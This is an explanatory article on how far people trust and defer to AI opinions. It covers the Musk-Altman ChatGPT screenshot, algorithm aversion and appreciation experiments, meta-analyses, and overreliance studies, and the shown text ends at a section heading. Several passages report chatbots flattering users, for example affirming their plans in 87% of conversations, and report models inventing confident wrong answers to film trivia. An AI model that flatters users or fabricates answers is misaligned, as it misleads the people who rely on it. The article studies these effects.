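# Trust in AI opinions: deference to machine judgement and the incentive to present human views as AI output

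## What does it mean to trust an AI's opinion?

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for facts, but also for judgements about which of two products is better, whether a friend behaved badly or which side of a political quarrel is right. Some then cite the answer as evidence when talking to someone else. Psychologists and communication researchers study when people accept judgements from machines, and whether they accept them more readily than the same judgements from other people. Computer scientists raised this question in the 1960s, and later researchers extended it to search engines, navigation systems and automated news.

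A public quarrel in August 2025 is a simple example of the practice. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, accused Apple of rigging its app store in favour of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, replied on the social network X that Musk reportedly manipulated X for personal benefit. According to Axios' *Musk-Altman rivalry devolves into lawsuit threats, insults in social media brawl* (2025), Musk posted a screenshot of a question to ChatGPT about which of the two was more trustworthy. The answer read "Elon Musk." NDTV printed the full prompt, which told the model to pick one of the two and "output only their name", along with Musk's caption: "There you have it." Grok, xAI's own model, generated a reply on X that supported Altman. Each company's model had favoured the head of the rival company, which made both answers look like admissions against interest.

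The prompt in Musk's screenshot ruled out an explanation, so readers had no reasons to check. Anyone the screenshot persuaded accepted the name because ChatGPT had produced it. This is an example of deference, which means adopting a source's judgement because the source gave it, without checking the reasons oneself.

Two claims about where this leads are easily confused. The first is that people, especially those who grow up with AI, may come to defer to machines more than to other humans. The second is that, if they do, someone who wants to spread a view could gain by presenting it as a machine's. This would be done through AI attribution, which means telling an audience that an AI produced a text or judgement, whether or not this is true. Musk's attribution was apparently true, but he also chose the question and the permitted form of the answer, and decided to publish it.

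Either claim could hold without the other. If everyone deferred to chatbots, people might consult their own and ignore other people's screenshots, so falsely attributing a view to AI would achieve little. Conversely, a speaker may benefit from false attribution even if only a few listeners defer to chatbots. Citing chatbots also annoys people. Stop Citing AI's campaign page *But ChatGPT Said…* asks readers not to paste chatbot replies to others as if they were authoritative. Its existence suggests that the habit is familiar, but doesn't show how common it is or how often it persuades anyone.

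### Using, believing and deferring

A tenant whose landlord refuses to return a deposit might have a chatbot correct the grammar of a letter of complaint. The tenant is then using the chatbot as a tool, and the judgement about the deposit remains the tenant's. If the tenant asks whether the landlord is entitled to the money, and weighs the answer along with a friend's opinion and the wording of the lease, the chatbot is an adviser. The tenant might also find the answer credible, which means judging a source or message to be believable, without acting on it. The tenant defers to the chatbot if they drop the complaint because its answer favoured the landlord, without looking at the lease or the law. If they drop it because they read the clause the chatbot pointed to and agreed with its interpretation, they have been persuaded.

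These differences matter because researchers seldom observe deference directly. Survey questions about trust in AI measure a general attitude. Respondents must imagine the system and the situation, and they face no consequences for a wrong answer. Credibility ratings are more specific, because people score a particular text for accuracy, bias or trustworthiness, but they need not act on the score. Other researchers record decisions, often as the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Even a changed decision may not show deference, because good reasons can persuade people whatever their source. Label experiments address this by giving everyone the same text and varying only what readers learn about who or what wrote it.

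Results can shift even within one kind of measure. Waddell (2025), in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, showed news stories to 820 people and varied whether the stated author was a human or an AI. The stated author made no statistically significant difference on nine of eleven outcomes. On the other two, participants found stories attributed to humans more authentic and more trustworthy. Different ways of measuring the same outcome also gave different results. Depending on the questionnaire item, someone could cite this experiment as evidence that readers distrust AI news or that they do not care.

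### How a chatbot's opinion comes about

Stop Citing AI describes a chatbot's reply as a prediction of which words are likely to come next. This is right about the mechanics but leaves out most of what determines which words are likely. It also doesn't establish how often the words are correct, which requires testing. An answer to a question such as Musk's forms in roughly five steps.

1. Developers collect a very large body of text and adjust the model's numerical parameters until it predicts well how each passage continues. Views that are common in the text, or that occur in contexts resembling the question, become more probable in the output. Developers influence this step by choosing and filtering the text, and so does everyone who writes enough of what they collect.

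2. Developers then train the model further on feedback. People, or other models working from written criteria, compare or score candidate answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. Whoever writes the criteria has a large say in whether a question about two businesspeople's honesty yields a name, a list of considerations or a refusal.

3. The company that runs a particular product adds a system prompt, meaning standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything. The operator can use it to set a tone, close off a subject or favour a position. Readers of the answer normally cannot see it.

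4. The user asks the question. The model computes its reply from everything in front of it, including the system prompt, earlier messages in the conversation and any web pages that the software has fetched. A leading question alters the probabilities. So does a hint about which answer the user hopes for, because many models show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user.

5. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the software draws one, usually at random in proportion to some version of those probabilities. It appends the result and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The same question can therefore produce different answers on different occasions.

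Because a model's answers are randomly sampled, a user can often get the answer they want by repeating the question. If a model gives a certain answer with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For example, if a model names Musk 30% of the time, someone who asks five times will get at least one "Elon Musk" with probability 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 83%, and can publish that answer and discard the rest. Nothing suggests that Musk did this, but the screenshot would look the same if he had, or if an earlier message outside the frame had told the model what to reply.

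A chatbot's "opinion" is one output produced under conditions that several people helped set, and it may not reflect a settled view that the model holds across occasions. A developer can shift the answers that millions of users receive, an operator can shift the answers in one product, and a user can shift the single answer that ends up in an argument. Human influence on text attributed to an AI ranges from shaping or selecting answers in these ways to forging the text outright.

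### ELIZA, algorithmic authority and the machine heuristic

People credited computers with judgement long before computers had much of it. At MIT in the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations by rearranging the user's words. Weizenbaum explained in *ELIZA* (1966) that the program scanned a sentence for keywords, chose a high-ranking one, used a template to split the sentence around it, and combined the pieces with a stock phrase. A template for sentences beginning "I am" could turn a remark about being unhappy into a question about how long the user had been unhappy. If the program found no keyword, it could print something like "Please go on."

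Weizenbaum explained that ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist because a therapist can pose as someone who knows almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has some purpose in asking, and ELIZA's users made the same assumption about the program. Some users were very hard to convince that no human was typing the replies. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) added that an odd response could even raise a user's opinion of the program, because the user invented a clever explanation for it. Users lost that high opinion only once the explanations became too strained. A lecture from the University of St Andrews, *Joseph Weizenbaum*, lists the reactions that shocked him, including users who wanted to talk to the program in private and therapists who suggested automated therapy.

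Weizenbaum warned that ELIZA showed "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding", and perhaps of judgement that deserves credibility, at a time when people increasingly made important decisions in response to computer output. The historical study *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he meant the program as a platform for experiments on how people interpret machines, but never ran them. His observations are striking, but there is no count of how many users reacted in this way. They also concern understanding more than opinion, since ELIZA issued no verdicts and so gave its users little to defer to.

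In 2009 the internet writer Clay Shirky proposed the term "algorithmic authority" for the decision to treat as authoritative "an unmanaged process of extracting value from diverse, untrustworthy sources" (quoted in P2P Foundation's *The emergence of algorithmic authority*). No human vouches for the result. Shirky's examples included Wikipedia and Google's ranking of web pages. A chatbot trained on the open web fits the description at least as well, although its developers manage the process much more than "unmanaged" implies.

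Shirky also tied authority to groups. Madisonian's *Legal and Algorithmic Authority* quotes his description of an authoritative source as one that "you and other members of your reference group trust together". This matters for the screenshot because a person who privately relies on ChatGPT gains nothing in an argument by citing it to people who think it worthless. A speaker has reason to attribute a view to AI only if they expect the audience to give its opinion some weight.

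Communication researchers most often explain trust in machine judgement by the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut of assuming that a machine is accurate, objective and free of motives. S. Shyam Sundar formulated it in 2008 for news selection, proposing that people assume a story chosen by a machine was chosen without ideological bias. As Waddell recounts, the idea grew partly out of a 2001 experiment by Sundar and Clifford Nass, whose participants rated news higher in quality when they believed that a computer, not an editor, had selected it. Of the four measures, only quality showed this effect; credibility, liking and representativeness did not. Later researchers extended the heuristic from selecting stories to writing them, and applying it to opinions is a further stretch.

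People also hold unflattering assumptions about machines. *Machine heuristic* (2024) reports three studies, with 1,129 participants in total, that produced a seven-item scale for measuring the strength of the shortcut. People described machines as "expert", "efficient" and "fair", but also as "rigid" and "superfluous". *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a positive heuristic, that algorithms are more objective and precise than people, from a negative one, that algorithms lack human subjective judgement. In its experiment with 291 American adults, both heuristics helped predict how far people trusted a fact-checking system. People may refine these beliefs for particular tasks as they gain experience. Research described in the University of Kansas's *Study prompts new theory of human-machine communication* found that people often preferred a human co-worker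 when expertise seemed important, and a machine for simple or embarrassing questions.

A person can hold the heuristic without responding to an AI label. In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people a short post from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. Participants who endorsed the heuristic more strongly gave higher ratings for credibility, objectivity and accuracy, but across the whole sample, ratings did not differ significantly between the human and AI profiles. A difference appeared only among strong believers in the heuristic, in an analysis added afterwards. The scale may partly measure a general readiness to believe sources. The result would mean that presenting a human view as AI output influences only some listeners.

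### Measuring the readiness to grant authority

*Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (Milella and Cabitza, 2026) studies something closer to deference than most surveys do. Milella and Cabitza coined "algority" for a person's tendency to treat algorithms as an authority on what is true, and therefore on what it is better to do, where the person might otherwise defer to a human expert. They treat trust and authority as related but separate, which makes trust a possible predictor of algority.

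The 610 respondents, all in Italy, first answered questions about trust in automation, belief in its near-perfect performance and respect for traditional authority. They then made choices in imagined situations. In one, they were falsely accused of a crime and chose between facing a judge, a jury, an AI that calculates the probability of their guilt, or judges who use such an AI. In another, they chose whether to follow a friend's directions to the friend's own house or a navigation system that conflicted with them. Other questions covered job interviews, mortgages, dating apps and whether AI makes fewer errors than renowned experts.

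Trust in automation was the most consistent predictor. It correlated most strongly with support for replacing experts (0.26), followed by expecting fewer errors from AI (0.22), openness to AI in the criminal case (0.18) and following the navigation system (0.16). These correlations are weak (a perfect one would be 1), and even the highest corresponds to only about 7% of the variation in respondents' rankings. Belief in near-perfect automation was a somewhat weaker predictor. Respondents with more respect for traditional authority were slightly less inclined to choose AI in the criminal case (−0.11), which is weak evidence against the idea that deference to machines is ordinary obedience to authority, directed at a machine. Milella and Cabitza judge the differences too small to change much in practice.

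The survey ran from November 2022 to January 2024. It started with computer science students in Milan and spread through acquaintances, and over 60% of respondents were under 26. Young, technically minded people are an interesting group to ask about the future, but the survey had too few older respondents to show whether young people's views are unusual. The scenarios were also hypothetical, so no respondent faced a real judge or missed a real turning.

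## Do people give more weight to advice from AI or from humans?

Researchers can ask people for an estimate, offer them advice and record what they do with it. This measures deference more directly than hypothetical questions about judges or navigation systems do. Many researchers use the judge-advisor system, which psychologists introduced in the 1990s to study how people take advice from one another.

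1. The participant estimates an unknown quantity, such as the weight of a person in a photograph.
2. The experimenter shows the participant an adviser's estimate and says who or what the adviser is.
3. The participant gives a final estimate, which may be the same as the first. Researchers often reward accuracy, so that ignoring good advice or following bad advice costs something.

The weight of advice is then:

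weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first guesses 100, receives advice of 160 and settles on 130, they have moved 30 of the 60 units toward the advice, so the weight they gave the advice is 30/60, or 0.5. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. An average of 0.5 across a group can mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half the group adopted the advice and half ignored it.

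Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that people usually move only 30–35% of the way towards another person's advice, although averaging their own guess with the advice would generally be more accurate. Giving little weight to a machine's advice therefore does not by itself show distrust of machines. Researchers need to compare it with the weight people give to a human's advice of the same quality. Algorithm aversion means giving the machine's advice less weight than the human's, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more.

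In the classic version, the adviser gives a number without reasons, so participants who move towards it do so mostly because of what they believe about its source. The weight of advice is therefore a fairly good measure of deference, at least for questions with numerical answers.

### Two results that framed the debate

Simple statistical formulas often predict better than experts do. Paul Meehl found this in 1954 when he reviewed 20 forecasting studies on subjects such as academic performance and parole violations. Many experts and laypeople still preferred human forecasts. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) proposed that people lose confidence in an algorithm too quickly after seeing it make a mistake.

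They tested this in five studies with almost 2,400 participants. In the first, 361 people played the part of admissions officers and predicted how successful real MBA students had been, using details from the students' applications. The researchers divided them at random into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned how far off each had been. Another saw 15 forecasts from a statistical model and the true results. A third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual result.

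The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in every study. Their errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on the MBA task, and 90–97% larger on a second task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. Yet in all four studies that varied what people saw beforehand, those who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it. Participants who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it beat the human. When Dietvorst and colleagues counted only the people who had seen the model win, the effect remained statistically significant in three of the four studies.

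Participants judged the model's errors more harshly than their own. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.49 among those who had watched only the model perform. Seeing their own errors, which were larger, did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves. Unrealistic expectations may have contributed. In the largest study, people with no experience of the airline task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The model got six right, and they got two. Participants also believed that humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, so they may have thought that a human could correct an error but the model could not.

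Four years later, Logg and colleagues reported an apparently opposite result. They asked 202 people to estimate a man's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds (he weighed 164). Some participants read that the number came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average estimate of people in an earlier experiment. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the people. The pattern held when participants forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they guessed how attractive and funny a stranger would find a potential date (0.38 against 0.26).

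Logg and colleagues showed the dating experiment to 119 researchers, many of them recruited through a mailing list for the study of judgement and decision making, and offered a prize for accurately predicting the result. On average, the researchers predicted that participants would give more weight to advice from people than to advice from an algorithm. Participants had done the opposite, by a slightly smaller margin than the one the researchers predicted.

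Logg and colleagues produced their "algorithmic" advice by averaging human guesses, so they could truthfully describe the same number as coming from people or from an algorithm. In the photograph task, participants gave the number 50% more weight when it was described as an algorithm's. Few experiments in this literature come closer to showing a reward for presenting human judgement as a machine's. However, the experiments tested guesses about body weight, chart positions and dating scores, and nobody in them was defending a contested view.

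The two sets of results are compatible, because Logg and colleagues studied people who had not yet seen the algorithm make a mistake. In the 2015 studies, participants who had not seen the model make errors either preferred it or were about evenly divided. Dietvorst and colleagues found that seeing errors reduces this initial willingness to use the model. Later writers often cited their article as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms, but Dietvorst and colleagues never claimed to show one.

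Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on whose judgement is the alternative. In most of the 2015 studies, people who rejected the model were choosing their own judgement. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone past performance, and found that 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own. Some apparent aversion to machines is therefore overconfidence, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people turned away from a model they had seen err when the alternative was a stranger's judgement.

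If these findings carry over to chatbots, a user who catches one inventing a court case should trust it less afterwards. A forecast of an MBA student's percentile can also be checked eventually, but no later event settles whether a friend behaved badly or which of two businesspeople is more trustworthy. Users seldom see a chatbot proved wrong on such questions, so they may continue to trust its opinions as people trust a machine before they have seen it fail.

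### Who listens, and how much they should

Experience in a subject can make people less willing to rely on algorithmic advice. Logg and colleagues gave the same four tasks to 301 online participants and 70 American national security professionals. Three of the tasks were forecasts, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. The online participants gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. This made the professionals less accurate, and their forecasts were worse than the online participants' when the advice came from an algorithm.

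In the photograph experiment, age had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the weight people gave to the algorithm's advice. Half the participants were 28 or younger, though, and none had grown up with chatbots.

People can give a machine more weight than a human and still give it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen participant, and the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 participants. The best weights would have been about 0.5 for the single person's advice and close to 1 for the algorithm's, but participants gave 0.24 and 0.34. They showed algorithm appreciation, yet fell further short of the best weight with the algorithm than with the human. Testing whether people also follow machines that are wrong requires experiments with bad advice.

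### What the pooled results show

By 2025 researchers had run hundreds of comparisons of how people respond to AI and to humans, and three teams combined the results statistically in meta-analyses. All three meta-analyses report Cohen's *d*, which is the average response to AI minus the average response to a human, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals differ). A negative *d* means people responded less favourably to AI.

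*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants over two decades of experiments and found an average aversion to AI of *d* = −0.21. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, this means people rate AI about 0.3 points lower than humans. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person rating the AI gives a higher score than a randomly chosen person rating the human about 44% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Someone watching a handful of people use AI would not notice this aversion, but it could matter to a company with a million customers.

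Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, found a similar average, −0.15, from 287 effect sizes and 119,358 people. Individual results ranged from −2.04 to 1.53, and little of this variation was due to chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular case, and all three teams put most of their effort into explaining the variation.

Drawing on 163 studies with about 82,000 reactions to AI in 93 decision contexts, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, argue that people's preference for AI or humans depends on whether they think AI is more capable at the task and whether they think the task requires attention to an individual's circumstances. People preferred AI (*d* = 0.27) only when they thought it more capable and saw no need to consider individual circumstances. In all other cases they preferred humans, and by a wider margin (*d* = −0.50).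 MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection and sorting large datasets as examples where people tend to favour AI, and therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis as examples where they resist it.

People tended to favour humans when they wanted personal treatment, even for tasks where AI seemed more capable. In an analysis that excluded eight outliers, Qin and colleagues found a *d* of −0.43 for such tasks, close to the −0.47 for impersonal tasks where AI seemed less capable. Under the conditions most favourable to AI, they estimated that 80% of true effects would lie between −0.14 and 0.67, so some of these comparisons should still favour humans.

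Requests for an opinion fall on both sides of this division. Someone choosing between two phones wants wide knowledge and doesn't need personalised advice, which favours AI, while someone deciding whether to leave a marriage wants an adviser who understands that marriage, which favours humans. But the framework concerns perceptions, and these may change as chatbots take in more of a user's history. Someone who has told a chatbot about their marriage for months may no longer see its advice as impersonal.

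The meta-analyses disagree on some points. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for intangible algorithms, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to robots. This may be because the teams included different studies and measured somewhat different reactions, but the conflict is still a reason for caution about the effect of any single factor.

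Two of the teams found that responses to AI had become less negative over time. Zehnle and colleagues report that aversion was close to zero in the most recent years, particularly in judgements of competence and performance. They also found smaller effects in more realistic studies, which suggests that artificial experiments exaggerated people's resistance. Li and colleagues estimated that *d* improved by 0.02 with each later year of publication. Studies from different years tested different people and different machines, so these trends cannot show whether individuals changed their minds or the machines got better.

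### How far older studies apply to chatbots

Much of this evidence predates the AI systems people now consult. Qin and colleagues included no article published after 2022, and ChatGPT appeared at the end of that year. Of the 287 effect sizes Li and colleagues collected, 37 concerned general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, and only seven came from real-world settings. The "AI" in these experiments was typically a specialised program, often a fictional one described in a sentence of the instructions.

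Some results suggest that people should be more accepting of chatbots than of AI on average. After adjusting for other differences between studies, Li and colleagues found that people accepted general-purpose AI more readily than specialised AI (by 0.28), and AI that only advised more readily than AI that acted by itself (by 0.34). A chatbot giving an opinion is both general-purpose and advisory. But people were less accepting when a task involved moral judgement (by 0.20) or sensitive personal information (by 0.23), and many of the opinions people seek from chatbots involve one or both.

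Chatbots also give reasons, answer objections and adapt to what the user has said, so researchers cannot separate deference from persuasion as easily in experiments with conversations as in experiments where the advice is just a number.

Another difference is that people decide for themselves whether to consult a chatbot, often after hearing from someone else. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, extended the idea of weighted advice to a person who hears from both a human adviser and their own AI assistant:

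final estimate = (first estimate + *a* × human advice + *b* × AI advice) / (1 + *a* + *b*)

Here *a* and *b* express how much the listener trusts each adviser relative to their own first estimate. If both equal 1, the final estimate is the average of the three numbers. Suppose the listener starts at 90, the AI will predictably answer 80, and the human adviser wants the listener to end at 100. If the adviser honestly says 100, the final estimate will be 90. The adviser has to say 130 to bring it to 100.

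So an adviser who expects listeners to check with a chatbot has a reason to exaggerate in the opposite direction. In the model, if the listener may or may not consult the AI, this incentive is strongest when the listener trusts AI moderately. It is weaker when the listener hardly trusts AI, because there is little to correct, and when the listener trusts it completely, because correction has no effect.

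Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an online game in which 69 participants made forecasts about city services. When participants had advice from two AI sources, an employer's system and a personal assistant, they gave their own first forecast roughly a third of the weight. When getting the personal assistant's advice took an extra step, some did not try to get it. A chatbot's influence therefore depends on how often people ask it as well as how much they trust its answers, and experiments that show everyone the advice measure only trust.

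### A conversation about a donation

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) let people talk to an adviser and then make a decision about money. They recruited 600 people and kept 572 after exclusions. The decision-makers entered a lottery for £97 and chose how to split the prize, if they won, between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's choice.

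One group discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, and another with a fellow participant whom the researchers had assigned as an adviser. A third group received no advice. Participants in the first two groups knew which kind of adviser they were meant to have, and stated a provisional donation before the chat began.

People rated the chatbot well above the human advisers on seven-point scales, at 5.82 against 4.45 for rationality and 5.64 against 4.35 for trustworthiness. They also found its advice more convincing and of higher quality. These differences correspond to a *d* of about 0.9, more than four times the average aversion that Zehnle and colleagues found, and in the opposite direction. By the same conversion as before, about 74% of the time a randomly chosen person rating the chatbot would give a higher score than one rating a human adviser.

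The donations did not follow the ratings. People who had talked to the chatbot gave £25.80 on average, those who had talked to a human gave £28.30, and those without advice gave £30.40. None of the differences was statistically significant. The data were about five times as probable if the two kinds of adviser had the same effect as if their effects differed, which is moderate evidence for no difference. The evidence that talking to the chatbot had no effect relative to receiving no advice was weaker, with the data 2.4 times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one. The study could have missed a real difference of a few pounds.

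The transcripts help to explain the ratings. The chatbot wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, while the human advisers wrote 65. It was more likely to give facts about the charity, state an opinion and justify its recommendation. It also affirmed what the person was planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for humans. Participants noticed that the chatbot's advice matched their initial opinion and reassured them, and those who felt their adviser agreed with them more, whether human or AI, found that adviser less manipulative. The high ratings may therefore reflect effort, information and flattery more than any belief about machines.

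A simpler explanation for the similar donations is that the chatbot and the humans gave nearly the same advice. Among advisers who suggested an amount, the chatbot's average was £36.70 and the humans' was £35.90, so average donations would have matched even if participants had deferred completely to either source. The experiment shows that a large advantage in ratings need not change behaviour, but it doesn't show what happens when a chatbot and a human recommend different things.

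Maier and colleagues also put the decision to the model without a conversation. It assigned the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation it suggested much less, apparently because it adjusted to what each person had said. Its advice therefore partly reflected the user's own view, even when the user took it as an impartial endorsement of their plan.

Another problem was that only 64% of the people who talked to a human believed that they had, even though the researchers had assured everyone that the study involved no deception. The main results were the same among those who believed it. The others' doubt suggests that people no longer assume they are chatting with a human when they text.

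### When the human is an expert

The human advisers in the donation experiment were untrained participants, and the length of their messages suggests they had little interest. People respond differently when the alternative to AI is a professional. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes two studies published in 2021 that compared AI with human experts in health care and finance.

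In the second study, participants imagined having either a tumour that might spread or stay harmless, or a portfolio full of oil and gas companies that renewable energy firms might soon outperform. They first judged whether to act immediately or wait a year, then received advice from a human expert or an AI and judged again. In both situations, they moved further towards the human expert's advice than towards the AI's, whether the advice was to act or to wait.

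The gap was wider in health care only because people responded more strongly to a doctor than to a financial adviser; they responded to the AI about equally in both fields. The preference for humans therefore depended on how much people trusted the profession, and participants reported more trust in medical professionals than in financial ones. The decisions were hypothetical and the AI was an unnamed "advanced computer system", so the result may not hold for someone with a real scan and a chatbot they use every day.

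These findings are consistent with the donation experiment because they compare AI with different humans. People can rate a chatbot above a stranger who types 65 words and still prefer an oncologist to a computer, so whether they trust AI more than humans depends on which humans it is compared with.

### Why ratings and behaviour diverge

Maier and colleagues found that people rated AI higher, and Aydin and Malle (2024), in *Dissociated Responses to AI*, found that people rated it lower, but people did not act differently in either study. Aydin and Malle's participants read about a difficult legal case, such as whether a prisoner should receive parole, and marked their position on a scale from 0 to 100. They then read an argument attributed to either a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor", with identical wording, and marked their position again.

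In the first of two studies, with 196 people, the arguments moved opinions on parole by 5 to 9 points. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no detectable difference to persuasion, but participants approved less of the AI. In the second study, 211 people heard opposing arguments from a human and an AI. The two were about equally persuasive, and people again preferred the human. They trusted the human's performance slightly more (3.47 against 3.14 for the AI) and had much more moral trust in the human (3.48 against 2.54), which covers qualities such as sincerity and benevolence.

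In the first study, people's approval of an adviser was almost unrelated to how far the adviser's argument moved them. Aydin and Malle conclude that people evaluate the content of advice separately from its source. An argument can therefore persuade a reader who dislikes its source, without the reader deferring to that source. The source may matter less when advice includes good reasons than it did when the advice was only a number.

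Other ratings of AI advice reflect the quality of the text. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts compared advice from language models with the most popular replies on the discussion site Reddit. They ranked the models higher on effectiveness, warmth and whether they would seek advice from the source again. But the human replies could compete after some unobtrusive polishing, which suggests that presentation accounted for part of the models' advantage. These rankings don't show whether people seeking advice would follow the models' recommendations.

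Pooled evidence weakly suggests that people favour AI more in their attitudes than in their behaviour. Qin and colleagues found this pattern. Li and colleagues found similar averages for the two (−0.12 for attitudes and −0.17 for behaviour), but a clear gap of 0.27 after adjusting for other differences between studies. People may be more reluctant to follow a machine's advice than to praise it because they have to live with the result.

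The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises another meta-analysis, which separates people who must decide whether to follow advice from bystanders who only evaluate it. Decision-makers preferred human advice, though less so when the matter had little personal relevance. Bystanders showed no significant overall preference. For example, people may rate an AI's health plan as highly as a human's but still be more likely to adopt the human's. Someone who reads a chatbot answer pasted into an online argument is usually a bystander.

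## Do people follow AI advice when it is wrong?

Overreliance means following a source more often than its accuracy warrants. Researchers cannot identify it only by measuring how much weight people give to advice, because relying heavily on an accurate adviser is sensible. They therefore ask questions with known answers and record how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

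Suppose an AI gives Ana and Ben the same 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong, and each person accepts 70 of them.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 65 of 70 (93%) | 5 of 30 (17%) | 70 |
| Ben | 49 of 70 (70%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | 70 |

Ana and Ben have the same totals, so recording only those would hide the difference between them. Ana's acceptance rate is 76 percentage points higher for good answers than for bad ones, while Ben accepts both at the same rate, as he would if he chose at random.

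Accepting wrong advice can be reasonable. If the AI gets 70 of 100 questions right, and Ben would get only 50 right by himself and can't tell which of its answers are wrong, he does best to accept them all. An experiment that gives people bad advice shows how far it can mislead them, but it is clearer evidence of overreliance if they had some reason to doubt the adviser.

These experiments require questions with known answers, so they use logic puzzles, film trivia and pictures of faces. Applying their results to opinions is an extrapolation.

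### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 participants, in which people could consult a chatbot while solving problems. The questions were adapted from a test in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

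In Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants consulted the chatbot on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made them more confident, even when it led to errors. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from handing over a limited task, such as arithmetic to a calculator, because in cognitive surrender the user also gives up evaluating the answer.

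The accuracy figures alone don't show that people skipped scrutiny, because someone who examined a wrong answer carefully and missed the flaw would get the same score as someone who copied it without thinking. Differences between participants are better evidence. People followed the AI more if they trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less, or scored lower on reasoning ability.

Shaw and Nave recorded whether people were right or wrong, but not whether they would have preferred not to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which participants could always decline to answer. The 3,132 participants faced six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Online text seldom mentions such details, so the language model used,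 Step 3.5 Flash, almost always made up a wrong answer.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the model declined 6%. In a repeat that used a fixed set of wrong answers from the model, the rates were 44% and 3%. In a later experiment, average confidence was 29.6 on a 100-point scale without AI and 75.9 with it. Among participants who were not paid for accuracy, those without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and those with AI answered 9.2% correctly. The AI group answered more questions but got fewer right, so some people must have given up correct answers they would have reached without AI.

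These participants lost nothing by giving a wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know", so they may have seen no harm in passing on the model's guess. In three of the experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues therefore also paid some people 10 cents for each correct answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, and left their pay unchanged if they said "I don't know". With AI available, these incentives raised the share of correct answers by five to seven percentage points, to 14–17%. That was still well below the 27–33% people achieved without AI under the same payment rule.

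Payment made people consult the model less, but those with AI still rarely declined to answer. In the experiment that reminded participants of the payment rule before every question, people with AI asked for its advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake. People with AI declined to answer 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for people without it. On these figures, someone with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, and someone without it would lose about 3 cents. The results were similar when the advice appeared automatically instead of on request.

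Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants who had found chatbots reliable elsewhere had some reason to expect a good answer. The experiments also don't show how often people get advice this bad. When the researchers tested more capable models, including GPT-5.5, on the same questions, all of them failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others.

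Neither these experiments nor Shaw and Nave's included a human adviser. Marcoccia and colleagues contrast their result with the usual finding that people give other people's advice too little weight. However, most of their participants knew little about the questions, and a stranger who confidently named the turtle's colour might have discouraged "I don't know" answers just as much as the AI did.

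### An assistant that is always wrong

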